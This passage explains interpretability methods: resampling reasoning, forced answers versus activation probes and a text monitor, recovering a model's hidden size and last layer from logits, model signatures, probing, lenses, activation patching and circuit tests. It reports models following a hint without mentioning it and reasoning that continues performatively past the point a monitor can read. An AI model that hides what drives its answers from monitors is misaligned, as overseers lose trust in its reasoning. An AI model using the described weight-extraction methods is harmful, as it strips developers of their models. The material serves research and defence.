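Some influences shift the expected answer gradually rather than in a sudden jump. Macar and colleagues gave a distilled DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, then chose responses that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the first few sentences of each response into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, then repeated this with more and more sentences. Across 40 questions, the hinted answer usually became more likely gradually. This suggests that the hint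 biased many small choices in the reasoning, so a search for one decisive sentence would miss most of its effect.

### Do attention-based measures agree?

Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with two measures that require access to the model's internals. One is how much attention a sentence receives from attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Sentences that received more of this attention also tended to have more influence on later sentences, as measured by resampling, but the average rank correlation was only 0.22.

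The other measure is how much the predictions for later sentences change when all attention to a sentence is blocked. Its average correlation with resampling was 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 responses.

The measures therefore agree more than chance would predict, but one measure's ranking is a poor guide to another's. Some disagreement is expected because resampling includes indirect effects, such as a plan that leads to a calculation that leads to a result, while blocking attention mainly captures direct ones. Blocking attention also puts the model in a situation it never encountered in training. There was more agreement about types of sentence. Planning and expressions of doubt scored highly on both attention from the selected heads and counterfactual importance.

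### Forced answers compared with activation probes

If a model's activations reveal its answer before its text does, can an outsider find it just as early by forcing an answer? Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At successive points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways:

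- by forcing an answer and reading the probabilities of A, B, C and D
- with an attention probe, a small classifier that combines activations from all the tokens so far
- with a monitor, another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read only the text and could decline to answer

On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers were much more accurate than the monitor early in the reasoning. The researchers call this reasoning performative because the model keeps deliberating in writing after its answer has become predictable. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

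The gap between two methods is the difference in how fast their accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the probe and the monitor was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. With forced answers in place of the probe, it was 0.505 and 0.010. For GPT-OSS, the gap fell less, from 0.435 on MMLU-Redux to 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond with the probe and from 0.334 to 0.185 with forced answers.

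These gaps compare both methods with a reader of the text. The comparison between probes and forced answers was less one-sided:

| Model | Test | More accurate at predicting the eventual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek, 1.5B and 7B | MMLU-Redux | Probes |
| Distilled DeepSeek, 14B and 32B | MMLU-Redux | Similar at first, probes in the second half |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU-Redux | Probes, where the two disagreed |
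| DeepSeek-R1 671B | MMLU-Redux | Forced answers in early disagreements, then little difference |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | GPQA-Diamond | Forced answers, slightly, where the two disagreed |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | Forced answers, where the two disagreed |

Probes thus detected the answer earlier mainly in the smallest models and in GPT-OSS on the easier test. For the largest model, forcing an answer early in the text worked at least as well as probing. The GPQA-Diamond results may understate what activations contain, because Boppana and colleagues trained the probes on MMLU questions and applied them to GPQA-Diamond without further training.

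Probes are more practical because they can run while the model writes, without a separate query at every step. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once a probe's confidence reached 95% cut token use on MMLU-Redux by 68% and retained 97% of the original accuracy.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) trained probes using answers they forced from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B after every sentence of the models' reasoning on mathematics, logic and science problems. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The largest rise came after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens in the Gemma model and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. The study excluded responses in which reasoning added little confidence or the model was already right without it, so these figures don't describe reasoning in general.

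The probes learned to predict from activations whether forcing an answer would produce no confident guess, a temporary guess or the final answer. They use less compute than forcing, but they can't detect an answer that forcing would miss, because their training labels come from forcing.

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after the jump has little or no effect on the answer. They tested this by changing 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the changes came after the jump and in 61% when they came before it. The conditions were not quite equivalent, because the altered later text still followed an intact solution, while the altered earlier text had nothing after it that might have corrected the errors.

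When a model checks its work and finds no mistake, its answer stays the same, but the same check might have changed the answer in another response that did contain a mistake. So even if a passage looks useless in hindsight because it left the answer unchanged, the model may not be able to safely skip passages like it.

### What a forced answer measures

A forced answer is the one a model would give if stopped at that point. It may differ from the answer the model eventually reaches, and the model may not have computed it before being stopped. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether the model can answer correctly at a given point from whether its answer stays correct at every later point. It also excludes cases where the model resumes its reasoning when cued to answer, since these don't show that an answer was available.

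Forcing an answer can make a model look more decided than it was, because the cue gives the model more steps of computation and prompts it for an answer it might not otherwise have worked out yet. Forcing can also hide information. Boppana and colleagues suggest that small models answer poorly when someone abruptly ends their reasoning because they would not have stopped there themselves.

The wording of the possible answers also matters. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of chosen phrases for "yes" and "no", then rescale the totals to sum to 1. If "yes" has a probability of 0.0002 and "no" 0.0001, "yes" is rescaled to 67%, although the model would almost certainly have written something else. They therefore describe the result as a preference among specified phrases, which may differ from what the model believes.

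They computed the probabilities of the answer phrases at each token because letting the model continue once isn't enough. If a model always picks the most likely token, restarting it from any point in its own response reproduces the rest exactly, so its answer would seem fixed from the first token, whatever its probabilities were. For Qwen3-4B on simple arithmetic questions, the preference settled on the eventual answer an average of 17 to 31 tokens before that answer appeared. This happened even when the answer was wrong, so early stability is not evidence of correctness.

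A forced answer can still be a good summary of a model's eventual response. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that the forecasting model EF-32B was only 1.9 percentage points more accurate with full reasoning than with forced answers on questions like those in its training. When the forced answer was wrong, the correct one was usually missing from the model's candidates.

Finding the answer in activations doesn't show how the model arrives at it either. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning predicted the final answer well on most tasks, and shifting the activations in the direction the probe identified often reversed that answer. According to the paper, the shift may have changed an early decision that then shaped the reasoning, or it may simply have made a different answer token more likely at the end.

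## What the logits reveal about the network's size and last layer

A model's outputs reveal some facts about how its network is built, because the last layer limits which combinations of logits can occur. With enough output distributions, a researcher can measure the network's width and reconstruct its last layer, apart from a choice of coordinates. This requires the logits or log-probabilities of thousands of tokens at a time, so in practice it works mainly on open-weight models.

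### Why logits fill only a small space

The logits after a prompt p are the product W · g(p), where W is the last layer's weight matrix and g(p) is the hidden vector that reaches that layer. The number of entries in g(p) is the hidden dimension, h. In the invented example below, the vocabulary has four tokens and h is 2. "Plane" has the row (1, 1) in W, and g(A) is (2, 1), so the logit for "plane" after prompt A is 1 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 3.

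| Next token | Row of W | Prompt A, hidden vector (2, 1) | Prompt B, hidden vector (1, 3) | Prompt C, hidden vector (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| bus | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| plane | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| taxi | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

Prompt C's logits are twice prompt A's minus prompt B's, and the same is true of the hidden vectors. Any other prompt would also give a weighted sum of A and B, because every pair of numbers is a weighted sum of (2, 1) and (1, 3). Someone who saw only the logits could notice that the logit for "plane" always equals "train" plus "bus", and that the logit for "taxi" always equals "train" minus "bus". Given these two equations, the four logits can vary in only two independent ways, and two is the hidden dimension.

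Only one of the two equations holds for log-probabilities. Each log-probability is the logit minus a constant that depends on the prompt, about 3.49 for prompt A. The log-probabilities after prompt A are therefore −1.49, −2.49, −0.49 and −2.49, and "plane" no longer equals "train" plus "bus". But "plane" plus "taxi" still equals twice "train", because the constant is subtracted twice on each side. Log-probabilities can thus fill one more dimension than logits, here three instead of two. Subtracting the mean from each vector of log-probabilities removes the extra dimension. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) explains that this gives the same numbers as subtracting the mean from the logits.

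The remaining equation also limits what the model can predict, because it means that the probability of "plane" times the probability of "taxi" equals the square of the probability of "train". If the model gives "plane" and "taxi" the same probability, it has to give "train" that probability too, even if the text says that no trains are running.

This limitation is known as the softmax bottleneck, after *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), which treats language modelling as matching a very large table of log-probabilities with one row per context. The rank of a table is the number of rows left after removing those that are mixtures of others. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) states the theorem that if h is smaller than the rank of the true table minus one, the model must get the distribution wrong for at least one context, however good its other layers are. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues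 that the last layer restricts training too. To first order, one training step can change the table of logits only by a table of rank at most 2h, while the ideal change can have a rank as high as the vocabulary size.

### Measuring the hidden dimension

With thousands of tokens, nobody can find the equations by eye. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, counts the independent directions instead. It takes a matrix Q with one logit vector per column and rewrites it as

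Q = U · Σ · Vᵀ

The columns of U are directions at right angles to each other. Σ holds the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest, which measure how far the logit vectors extend in each direction. V specifies how to combine the directions to get each prompt's logits. For the three prompts in the table, the singular values are 6.71, 5.48 and 0. Two are above zero, so the hidden dimension is 2.

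Real models compute with rounded numbers, so the leftover singular values are small but not zero. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues therefore estimated the hidden dimension by looking for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. They tested this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts they could not find the dimension, because each new prompt added another large singular value. With more prompts, the number of large values stopped growing. The largest drop came after value 2,047, so their estimate was one too low.

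| Model | Actual hidden dimension | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA-65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The method's estimate for GPT-2 Small was 11 below the model's actual hidden size of 768. To find out why, the researchers examined the model's final hidden vectors for 10,000 prompts. At the model's default precision, these vectors varied in only 757 directions. At a higher precision they varied in all 768, but about a dozen directions were much weaker than the rest. The method therefore measures how many directions a model detectably uses, which can be fewer than its architecture provides.

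Any set of tokens larger than the hidden dimension is almost certain to give the same measurement as the whole vocabulary, so about 2,100 tokens would be enough for Pythia-1.4B. The hidden dimension is a useful clue to a model's total size, since wider models usually have more parameters, but it doesn't give the number of layers.

The singular values can also show how the model normalises its hidden vectors before the last layer. Most models use either RMSNorm, which rescales each vector to a fixed length, or LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries before rescaling and so removes one dimension. A constant vector that the model adds afterwards usually hides this loss. Carlini and colleagues cancelled the constant by subtracting the average logit vector from each logit vector. The measured dimension then fell by one for models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, but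 not for LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm.

### Recovering the last layer

SVD also recovers the last layer, W, but only multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix G, so that U · Σ = W · G. To check this on the six open models, Carlini and colleagues looked for the G that best matched the recovered matrix to the published weights. The typical error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for randomly initialised weights. The freedom to choose G doesn't alone explain the close match, because each column of G has only h unknowns and has to fit one equation for every token in the vocabulary.

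More prompts would not reveal G. Suppose a second network replaces the hidden vector (a, b) in the earlier example with (a + b, b), and has these rows in its last layer:

| Next token | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| train | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| bus | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| plane | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| taxi | (1, −1) | (1, −2) |

For prompt A, the second network's hidden vector is (3, 1), and its logits are again 2, 1, 3 and 1. The two networks give the same logits for every prompt, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. But the rows for "train" and "bus" are 90 degrees apart in the first network and 135 degrees apart in the second. A last layer recovered this way therefore doesn't show which tokens have similar vectors. The linear identifiability theorem gives conditions under which two models with identical outputs can differ only by such a change of coordinates.

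Normalisation narrows the possibilities. If the first network rescales its hidden vectors to a length of √5, they all lie on a circle, and the second network's vectors (a + b, b) lie on a tilted ellipse. A researcher who knows that the true hidden vectors lie on a circle can therefore rule out the second network. The only changes of coordinates left are rotations and reflections, which keep the vectors on the circle. These preserve lengths and angles, so the researcher could then compare the vectors of different tokens.

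With more dimensions, the circle becomes a sphere and the ellipse an ellipsoid. Carlini and colleagues had already described this refinement, and *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) analysed its geometry and tested it on a toy model with a hidden dimension of 64. Fitting the ellipsoid recovered the last layer up to a rotation or reflection, with an error of about 6 · 10⁻¹⁶, the limit of the computer's precision. No method that uses only logits can determine that rotation or reflection, because rotating or reflecting the hidden vectors and changing W to match leaves every logit unchanged.

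Khilar also added random noise to the logits, and still measured the hidden dimension correctly when the noise was as large as the logits. The error in the recovered last layer grew in proportion to the noise, so a model's hidden dimension is much easier to determine than its last layer.

The ellipsoid is impractical to find in large models. Finlayson and colleagues calculate that for a hidden dimension of h, the ellipsoid has h(h + 3)/2 unknowns, so a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 would require about 8.4 million outputs, while SVD needs little more than 4,096. The time to fit the ellipsoid grows with the sixth power of h, so doubling the hidden dimension takes 64 times as long. They recovered the ellipsoid accurately for a model with one million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. Extrapolating from tests with up to 256 dimensions, they estimate that fitting it for a typical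 model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years, though they caution that this estimate is rough.

### Why recovery stops near the last layer

All of this works because a single linear step turns the final hidden vectors into logits. The earlier layers are nonlinear. In another toy model, Khilar fed eight independent numbers through a nonlinear layer with 32 units to produce hidden vectors with 64 entries. SVD found 40 dimensions, which matches the 8 dimensions of the layer's input plus one for each of its 32 units, but it couldn't detect that the layer was nonlinear.

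Another measurement, the intrinsic dimension, is the number of directions in which a set of points varies within a small neighbourhood. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number is enough to locate a point on it, but containing the circle takes a two-dimensional plane. The hidden vectors in Khilar's model had an intrinsic dimension of 7 or 8, far below 40. In a model without the nonlinear layer, the two figures were almost equal, at 62 and 64. A large gap is therefore a sign that an earlier nonlinear layer has mapped a smaller set of values into a larger space.

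This gives some information about the layer below but doesn't recover its weights, and most of the weights in Khilar's model can't be recovered. The layer's input varies in only 8 of 64 directions, so weights that respond to the other 56 never affect an output. This leaves 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in the layer's first matrix undetermined. The number of units is also uncertain, since adding two units that cancel each other changes no output. These results are for toy models, and Khilar leaves open whether a similar impossibility proof exists for realistic ones.

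Researchers have recovered deeper layers of simpler networks by changing a numerical input very slightly and measuring how the output responds. Carlini and colleagues point out that this doesn't work with language models because their inputs are tokens, which can't be changed slightly. Attention, normalisation and rounding also make the deeper layers harder to recover.

### Low rank over longer continuations

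The last layer limits the logits a model can produce for a single next token. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) reports a similar limit on what a model predicts over many tokens. The paper's extended logit matrix has a row for each "history" (the beginning of a text) and a column for each pairing of a "future" (a possible continuation) with a candidate for the token after it. Each entry is that token's logit after the history and the future, minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

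For example, the entry in the row for "Fog closed the airport, so she" and the column for "took the" and "train" is the centred logit of "train" after "Fog closed the airport, so she took the". Another entry in the same row might be the centred logit of "taxi" after the same history followed by "called a". With enough futures, a row holds everything needed to continue the text from that history. If the matrix has a low rank, every row is a weighted sum of the rows for a few histories.

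The softmax bottleneck doesn't imply that the extended matrix has low rank. In a model with a hidden dimension of 1, the logits are always multiples of one fixed vector, but the multiple could depend in any way on the combination of history and future. If 1,000 histories and 1,000 futures are each numbered from 1 to 1,000, the multiple might be 1 when the two numbers match and 0 otherwise. No row would then be a mixture of the others, so the extended matrix would have rank 1,000, although the matrix for a single next token would have rank 1. If the extended matrix covered all texts of a given length, its rank could grow exponentially with that length.

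Golowich and colleagues measured the matrix for five open models, with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures and the 50 most likely tokens after each future. Four of the models were transformers, and the fifth was Mamba, which has a different architecture. None of the matrices had an exactly low rank, but all were close to one that did. The i-th singular value fell roughly as

σ(i) ≈ C · i^(−α)

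where C is a constant and α was about 0.54 for OLMo-7b. An α of 1/2 is an important threshold. Above it, a fixed rank can achieve a given relative error however large the matrix becomes. Below it, the required rank grows with the matrix. The researchers also converted the low-rank approximations back into probabilities and measured their average KL divergence from the model's predictions. This error fell as a power of the rank too, at a similar rate in smaller parts of the matrix.

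They expect the pattern to continue for matrices far too large to compute. This is plausible, but α is only slightly above the threshold, and they note in an appendix that it tends to fall a little as the matrix grows. Even if α stayed at 0.536, halving the relative error for a very large matrix would take over 200 million times the rank. The low-rank pattern is therefore real, but it doesn't provide a small model that could replace the original.

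The regularity comes from training. In OLMo-1b before training, α was about 0.37. The error of the low-rank approximation dropped sharply early in training, then rose slowly towards its final value, and Golowich and colleagues don't know why.

### Generating text from unrelated prompts

If the low rank is a real feature of the model, the mixing weights that reproduce a history's row should also work for futures that weren't used to calculate them. Golowich and colleagues found that they largely do. The relationships between histories were similar when the researchers replaced the futures with randomly shuffled tokens, and also carried over from one trained model to another.

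They then used the weights to generate text. Starting with a target prompt, they found weights v(h) that approximated its row as a mixture of the rows of 40,000 other histories. For each new token, they ran the model on the other histories, each followed by the tokens generated so far, and sampled from

softmax(Σ v(h) · logits after history h and the new tokens)

A test of this method used OLMo-1b with 50 prompts from Wikipedia, generating 15 tokens at a time. The method's predictions were closer to the model's real ones than were predictions from the same model limited to five tokens of context, or from an earlier version saved at the end of its first training stage. One prompt introduced a radio station in Oklahoma, and the generated text named another station that it was relaying. The method still beat both comparisons when all the other histories were shuffled tokens, though by a smaller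 margin.

Another comparison used weights calculated from the next token's logits alone. The first token generated with them was good, but the text soon got worse. This is the best evidence that the extended matrix captures something the last layer doesn't.

The target prompt contributed more to the result than "unrelated prompts" suggests, because the researchers had to run the model on that prompt followed by thousands of futures to calculate the weights. The experiment shows that a fixed mixture can predict how the model will continue a text, but not that the model can do so without processing the prompt.

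### A simpler model with the same outputs

An input-switched affine network, or ISAN, is a simple type of language model proposed in 2017. It summarises the text so far in a state x of d numbers. The next token's probabilities are softmax(B · x), and after choosing a token z, the network updates its state by multiplying it by a matrix for that token:

new x = A(z) · x

Such a network always has a low-rank extended logit matrix. If the state after a history is x, the future "took the" changes it to A(the) · A(took) · x, and the logits are B · A(the) · A(took) · x. The matrix multiplying x depends only on the future, not on the history. Each row of the extended matrix is therefore a linear function of the d numbers in x, and the rank can't exceed d.

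Golowich and colleagues prove that the converse is true if A and B may differ between positions in the text. A language model over texts of a fixed length has exactly the same output probabilities as an ISAN with d numbers if and only if its extended matrices all have rank d or less. There is one extended matrix for each way of dividing the text into a history and a future. The result concerns a model's outputs, not how it computes them, and real models meet the condition only approximately.

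In December 2025 the same researchers gave an algorithm for learning a model with this structure (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*). It queries the model for the next token's logits after texts of its choice and builds a second model with similar outputs. The time and the number of queries grow only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. The total variation distance between the two models' distributions over whole texts is at most a polynomial in these quantities and the error of the low-rank approximation.

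The guarantee depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the algorithm can get the full logits after any text. Ordinary samples aren't enough, because even a model of rank 2 can encode a noisy parity problem. To solve one, the learner must find which bits of a string determine an odd-or-even answer when some of the answers are wrong, and most researchers believe no efficient algorithm can do this.

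Second, the error of the best rank-d approximation, averaged over typical texts, must fall as 1/d^C for a sufficiently large constant C. In OLMo2-1b it fell only as about 1/d^0.1, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the decay observed in real models. A simplified version of the algorithm still learned a model of rank 4,000 from a small network trained on children's stories. This model wrote readable but odd sentences, such as one in which an upset baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper".

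### Identifying models from their outputs

The same geometry can reveal which model produced an output. Different models have different ellipsoids, and two of them almost never share a point, so Finlayson and colleagues propose using the ellipsoid as a signature. Someone who knows a model's last layer can take a full set of log-probabilities, undo the layer's transformation and check whether the result has the right length. The check needs only one predicted token and doesn't require the prompt.

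They tested this on OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. The model that had produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the final version of OLMo 2 from the last checkpoint before it. The signature is hard to fake because the only known way to produce new points on the ellipsoid is to fit it first, which is hard.

The order of the tokens alone can identify a model. In the four-token example, "train" always ranks between "plane" and "taxi", so only 8 of the 24 possible orders can occur. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a real vocabulary, only an extremely small fraction of orders can occur. The researchers tested whether other models could have produced 100 full rankings taken from Pythia-70M. None could, including a copy of Pythia-70M after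 one more training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. They also prove that constructing another last layer that allows a given set of rankings is NP-hard.

These signatures identify one exact set of weights. They can show whether leaked weights belong to a particular model, but any further training erases them, so they can't show that one model is descended from another.

Comparing how models score the same texts is better suited to finding relatives. Oyama and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, had 1,018 open models score 10,000 short texts. Each model's log-probabilities for these texts form a vector that serves as its position on a map. For two models p and q, they use the approximation

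2 · KL(p ‖ q) ≈ variance of (log p(text) − log q(text))

If the differences on three texts were 5, 2 and 2, their variance would be 2 and the estimated divergence would be 1 nat per text. The approximation assumes that both models are close to the distribution the texts come from. Its main advantage is that each model scores the texts only once, instead of once for every model it is compared with.

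Nine of the ten models closest to Meta's Llama-3-8B had Llama 3 in their names. The closest neighbours of CodeGemma-2B, a model for programming, were mostly code models from other developers, though they were much further away. Models can therefore be near each other on the map because they share ancestry or because they were trained on similar data.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) placed successive training checkpoints of the Pythia models on such a map. The models' positions settled early in training, while their weights kept drifting.

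## How probing, layer decoding and circuit analysis work

To study the layers that logits reveal little about, researchers record a model's activations while it runs, and some methods also change them.

### Probes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's sixth layer distinguishes nouns from verbs. She runs the model on text with a part-of-speech label for every word, saves the sixth-layer vector at each word, and trains a probe to predict the labels from the vectors. The simplest type, a linear probe, computes

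ŷ = softmax(W · h + b)

Here h is the saved vector, and W and b hold the numbers the probe learns. The model stays unchanged. If the probe is accurate on new text, the layer contains the information in a form a simple calculation can extract.

A probe can also do well by learning the task itself. Given enough examples, it could memorise that the vector for "airport" goes with the answer "noun", even if the layer encodes nothing about grammar. Barez and colleagues recommend checking for this with a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on labels assigned to words at random, so that every "airport" might be a verb and every "closed" a noun. The probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If one probe scores 97% on the real labels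 and 92% on the random ones, and a simpler probe scores 95% and 70%, the simpler probe is better evidence that the layer encodes grammar, although it is less accurate.

Even a selective probe may find information that the model never uses. Amnesic probing tests for this by removing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If the probe relies on a single direction w, the researcher replaces h with

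h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) · w

For example, if h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), then h′ is (1, −1), and h′ · w is zero. Other directions may carry the same information, so the researcher can train a new probe on the altered vectors and repeat the step.

If removing information from a model makes it worse at a task, the model probably used that information, although the removal may also have damaged something else. If its performance doesn't change, the model may still have used the information, because it may have another copy elsewhere. Some applications don't need a causal test. For example, a safety filter that only has to flag a hidden trigger can use any direction that reliably detects it.

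### Decoding the middle layers

The logit lens feeds a middle layer's vector straight into the last layer. It needs no training or labels, and one run of the model gives a prediction for every layer. Predictions from early layers tend to be spread over many tokens, and they narrow towards the final prediction in later layers.

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores information in the same format as the last layer. In the earlier four-token example, a final vector of (3, −1) made "taxi" the most likely token, with a logit of 4. Suppose a middle layer holds the same two numbers in the opposite order, (−1, 3). The logit lens would then give "bus" the highest logit, 3, and "taxi" the lowest, −4, although the layer already contains all the information needed to predict "taxi".

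The tuned lens corrects for this with a separate translation for each layer:

softmax(W · (A · h + b))

Here W is the model's last layer. Training on ordinary text adjusts A and b to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final output distribution. In the example, A would learn to swap the two numbers.

Because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final outputs, it may show the final answer to a two-step calculation when the layer being decoded holds the intermediate result. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that it skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

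The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, is a newer alternative. It uses derivatives, averaged over many prompts, to estimate how a change in a middle layer's vector affects the final vectors at that position and later ones. This shows which tokens the vector tends to promote, even if the model would write them only later. The method works best in the middle of the network, at about 38–92% of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It decodes one token at a time, so a word like "photoperiodism" might appear only as "photo".

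A lens shows what a researcher can decode from an activation, but the later layers may not use that information. Testing whether they do requires changing the activation.

### Activation patching with a logit difference

Activation patching makes this change by copying in an activation from another run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give a pair of prompts from a task that researchers have studied closely in GPT-2:

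- Original: "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for"
- Altered: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for"

The original prompt should continue with "Mary". The altered prompt has the same structure but contains nothing that favors "Mary" over "John". The researcher runs the altered prompt and saves the activations. She then runs the original prompt but replaces one attention head's output with the saved version. The logits below are invented.

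| Run on the original prompt | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Head A replaced | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Head B replaced | 14 | 10 | 4 |

A logit difference of 4 means that "Mary" is about 55 (e⁴) times as likely as "John". Replacing head A reduces this to about 2.7 (e¹) times, so head A carries information that helps the model choose between the names. Replacing head B lowers both logits by 3, which doesn't affect the choice. Head B may help the model recognise that a name should come next, which the logit difference, by design, doesn't measure.

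The researcher can also patch in the other direction, copying head A's activation from the original run into the altered one to see whether the preference for "Mary" returns. Either way, the result supports a causal claim about head A for these prompts and this replacement, but it doesn't explain what head A computes. A negative result is ambiguous because if two heads do the same job, replacing only one may change nothing, just as leave-one-out gave both museum clues a score of zero.

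Changing a prompt is also a causal experiment, but on the input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, investigated why the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code. The function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random number by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses, typically as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which doesn't affect what the code does, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

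The misleading names therefore caused most of the errors, and showing this didn't require looking inside the network. The experiment doesn't show which heads or layers carried the effect, but patching could help find them.

### Finding a circuit and testing it

Patching one part at a time doesn't show how the parts work together. Circuit discovery searches for a small set of parts and connections that can produce a behaviour without the rest of the network. The ACDC algorithm starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal on one connection at a time with the signal from an altered prompt, and deletes the connection if the output hardly changes. Edge attribution patching is faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effects of many connections at once, but the estimates can miss nonlinear effects and interactions. Both methods produce a diagram,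 but researchers still have to work out what each part does.

To test a circuit, researchers replace the activations of everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. For the task with John and Mary, the usual score is

faithfulness = (logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (logit difference of the full model) · 100%

In 2023 Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for a circuit they had found by hand in GPT-2. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with different replacements. The score rose substantially when they replaced individual connections instead of whole heads, and the median was well above 100% when they also respected the token positions in the circuit's definition. The score fell when they replaced activations at every position, and also when they used activations from another prompt instead of an average over many prompts.

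The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences before dividing gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Calculating the percentages first also gave higher scores for the GPT-2 circuit. Its scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be good even if the circuit fits many single prompts poorly.

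Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct way to replace activations, because the choice partly defines the task. Setting activations to zero also removes the mechanism that makes the model predict a name, so the circuit has to include that mechanism. Replacing them with an average over similar prompts leaves the mechanism intact, so the circuit only needs the parts that select the right name. Researchers therefore need to decide which task the circuit should perform and report exactly how they replaced activations. If they define a circuit by its connections, they also need to test it by replacing the activations passed along those connections.

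Miller and colleagues tested this idea on two tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs instead of training them. Three discovery algorithms had failed to fully recover the correct circuits. All three succeeded once the team defined the correct circuits using the same type of replacement that the algorithms used.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a precise test may not single out one circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logic functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for them to check every possible circuit. Many different circuits reproduced the output perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

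For example, XOR can be computed through different intermediate steps that always give the same answer. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first input is true without the second, or the second without the first.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing the neurons and checking whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. In the same network, both algorithms had matches that passed perfectly, each in more than one place.

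These results show that the usual causal tests don't guarantee a unique explanation. They don't show how often this problem occurs in large language models, where an exhaustive search is impossible. One response is to accept any explanation that correctly predicts or controls the model's behaviour. Researchers who want to know the actual mechanism need stricter criteria, or several different tests that the same explanation must pass. Circuits are also incomplete in practice, typically accounting for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues.

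### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

Heads and layers are coarse units, while single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, breaks activations down into more specific units called features. It is a small network that learns to write each activation from one place in the model as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

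h ≈ z(1) · d(1) + z(2) · d(2) + …

Each d is the direction of a feature, and each z is the feature's strength, which is usually zero. Training minimises

‖h − reconstruction‖² + λ · Σ |z(i)|

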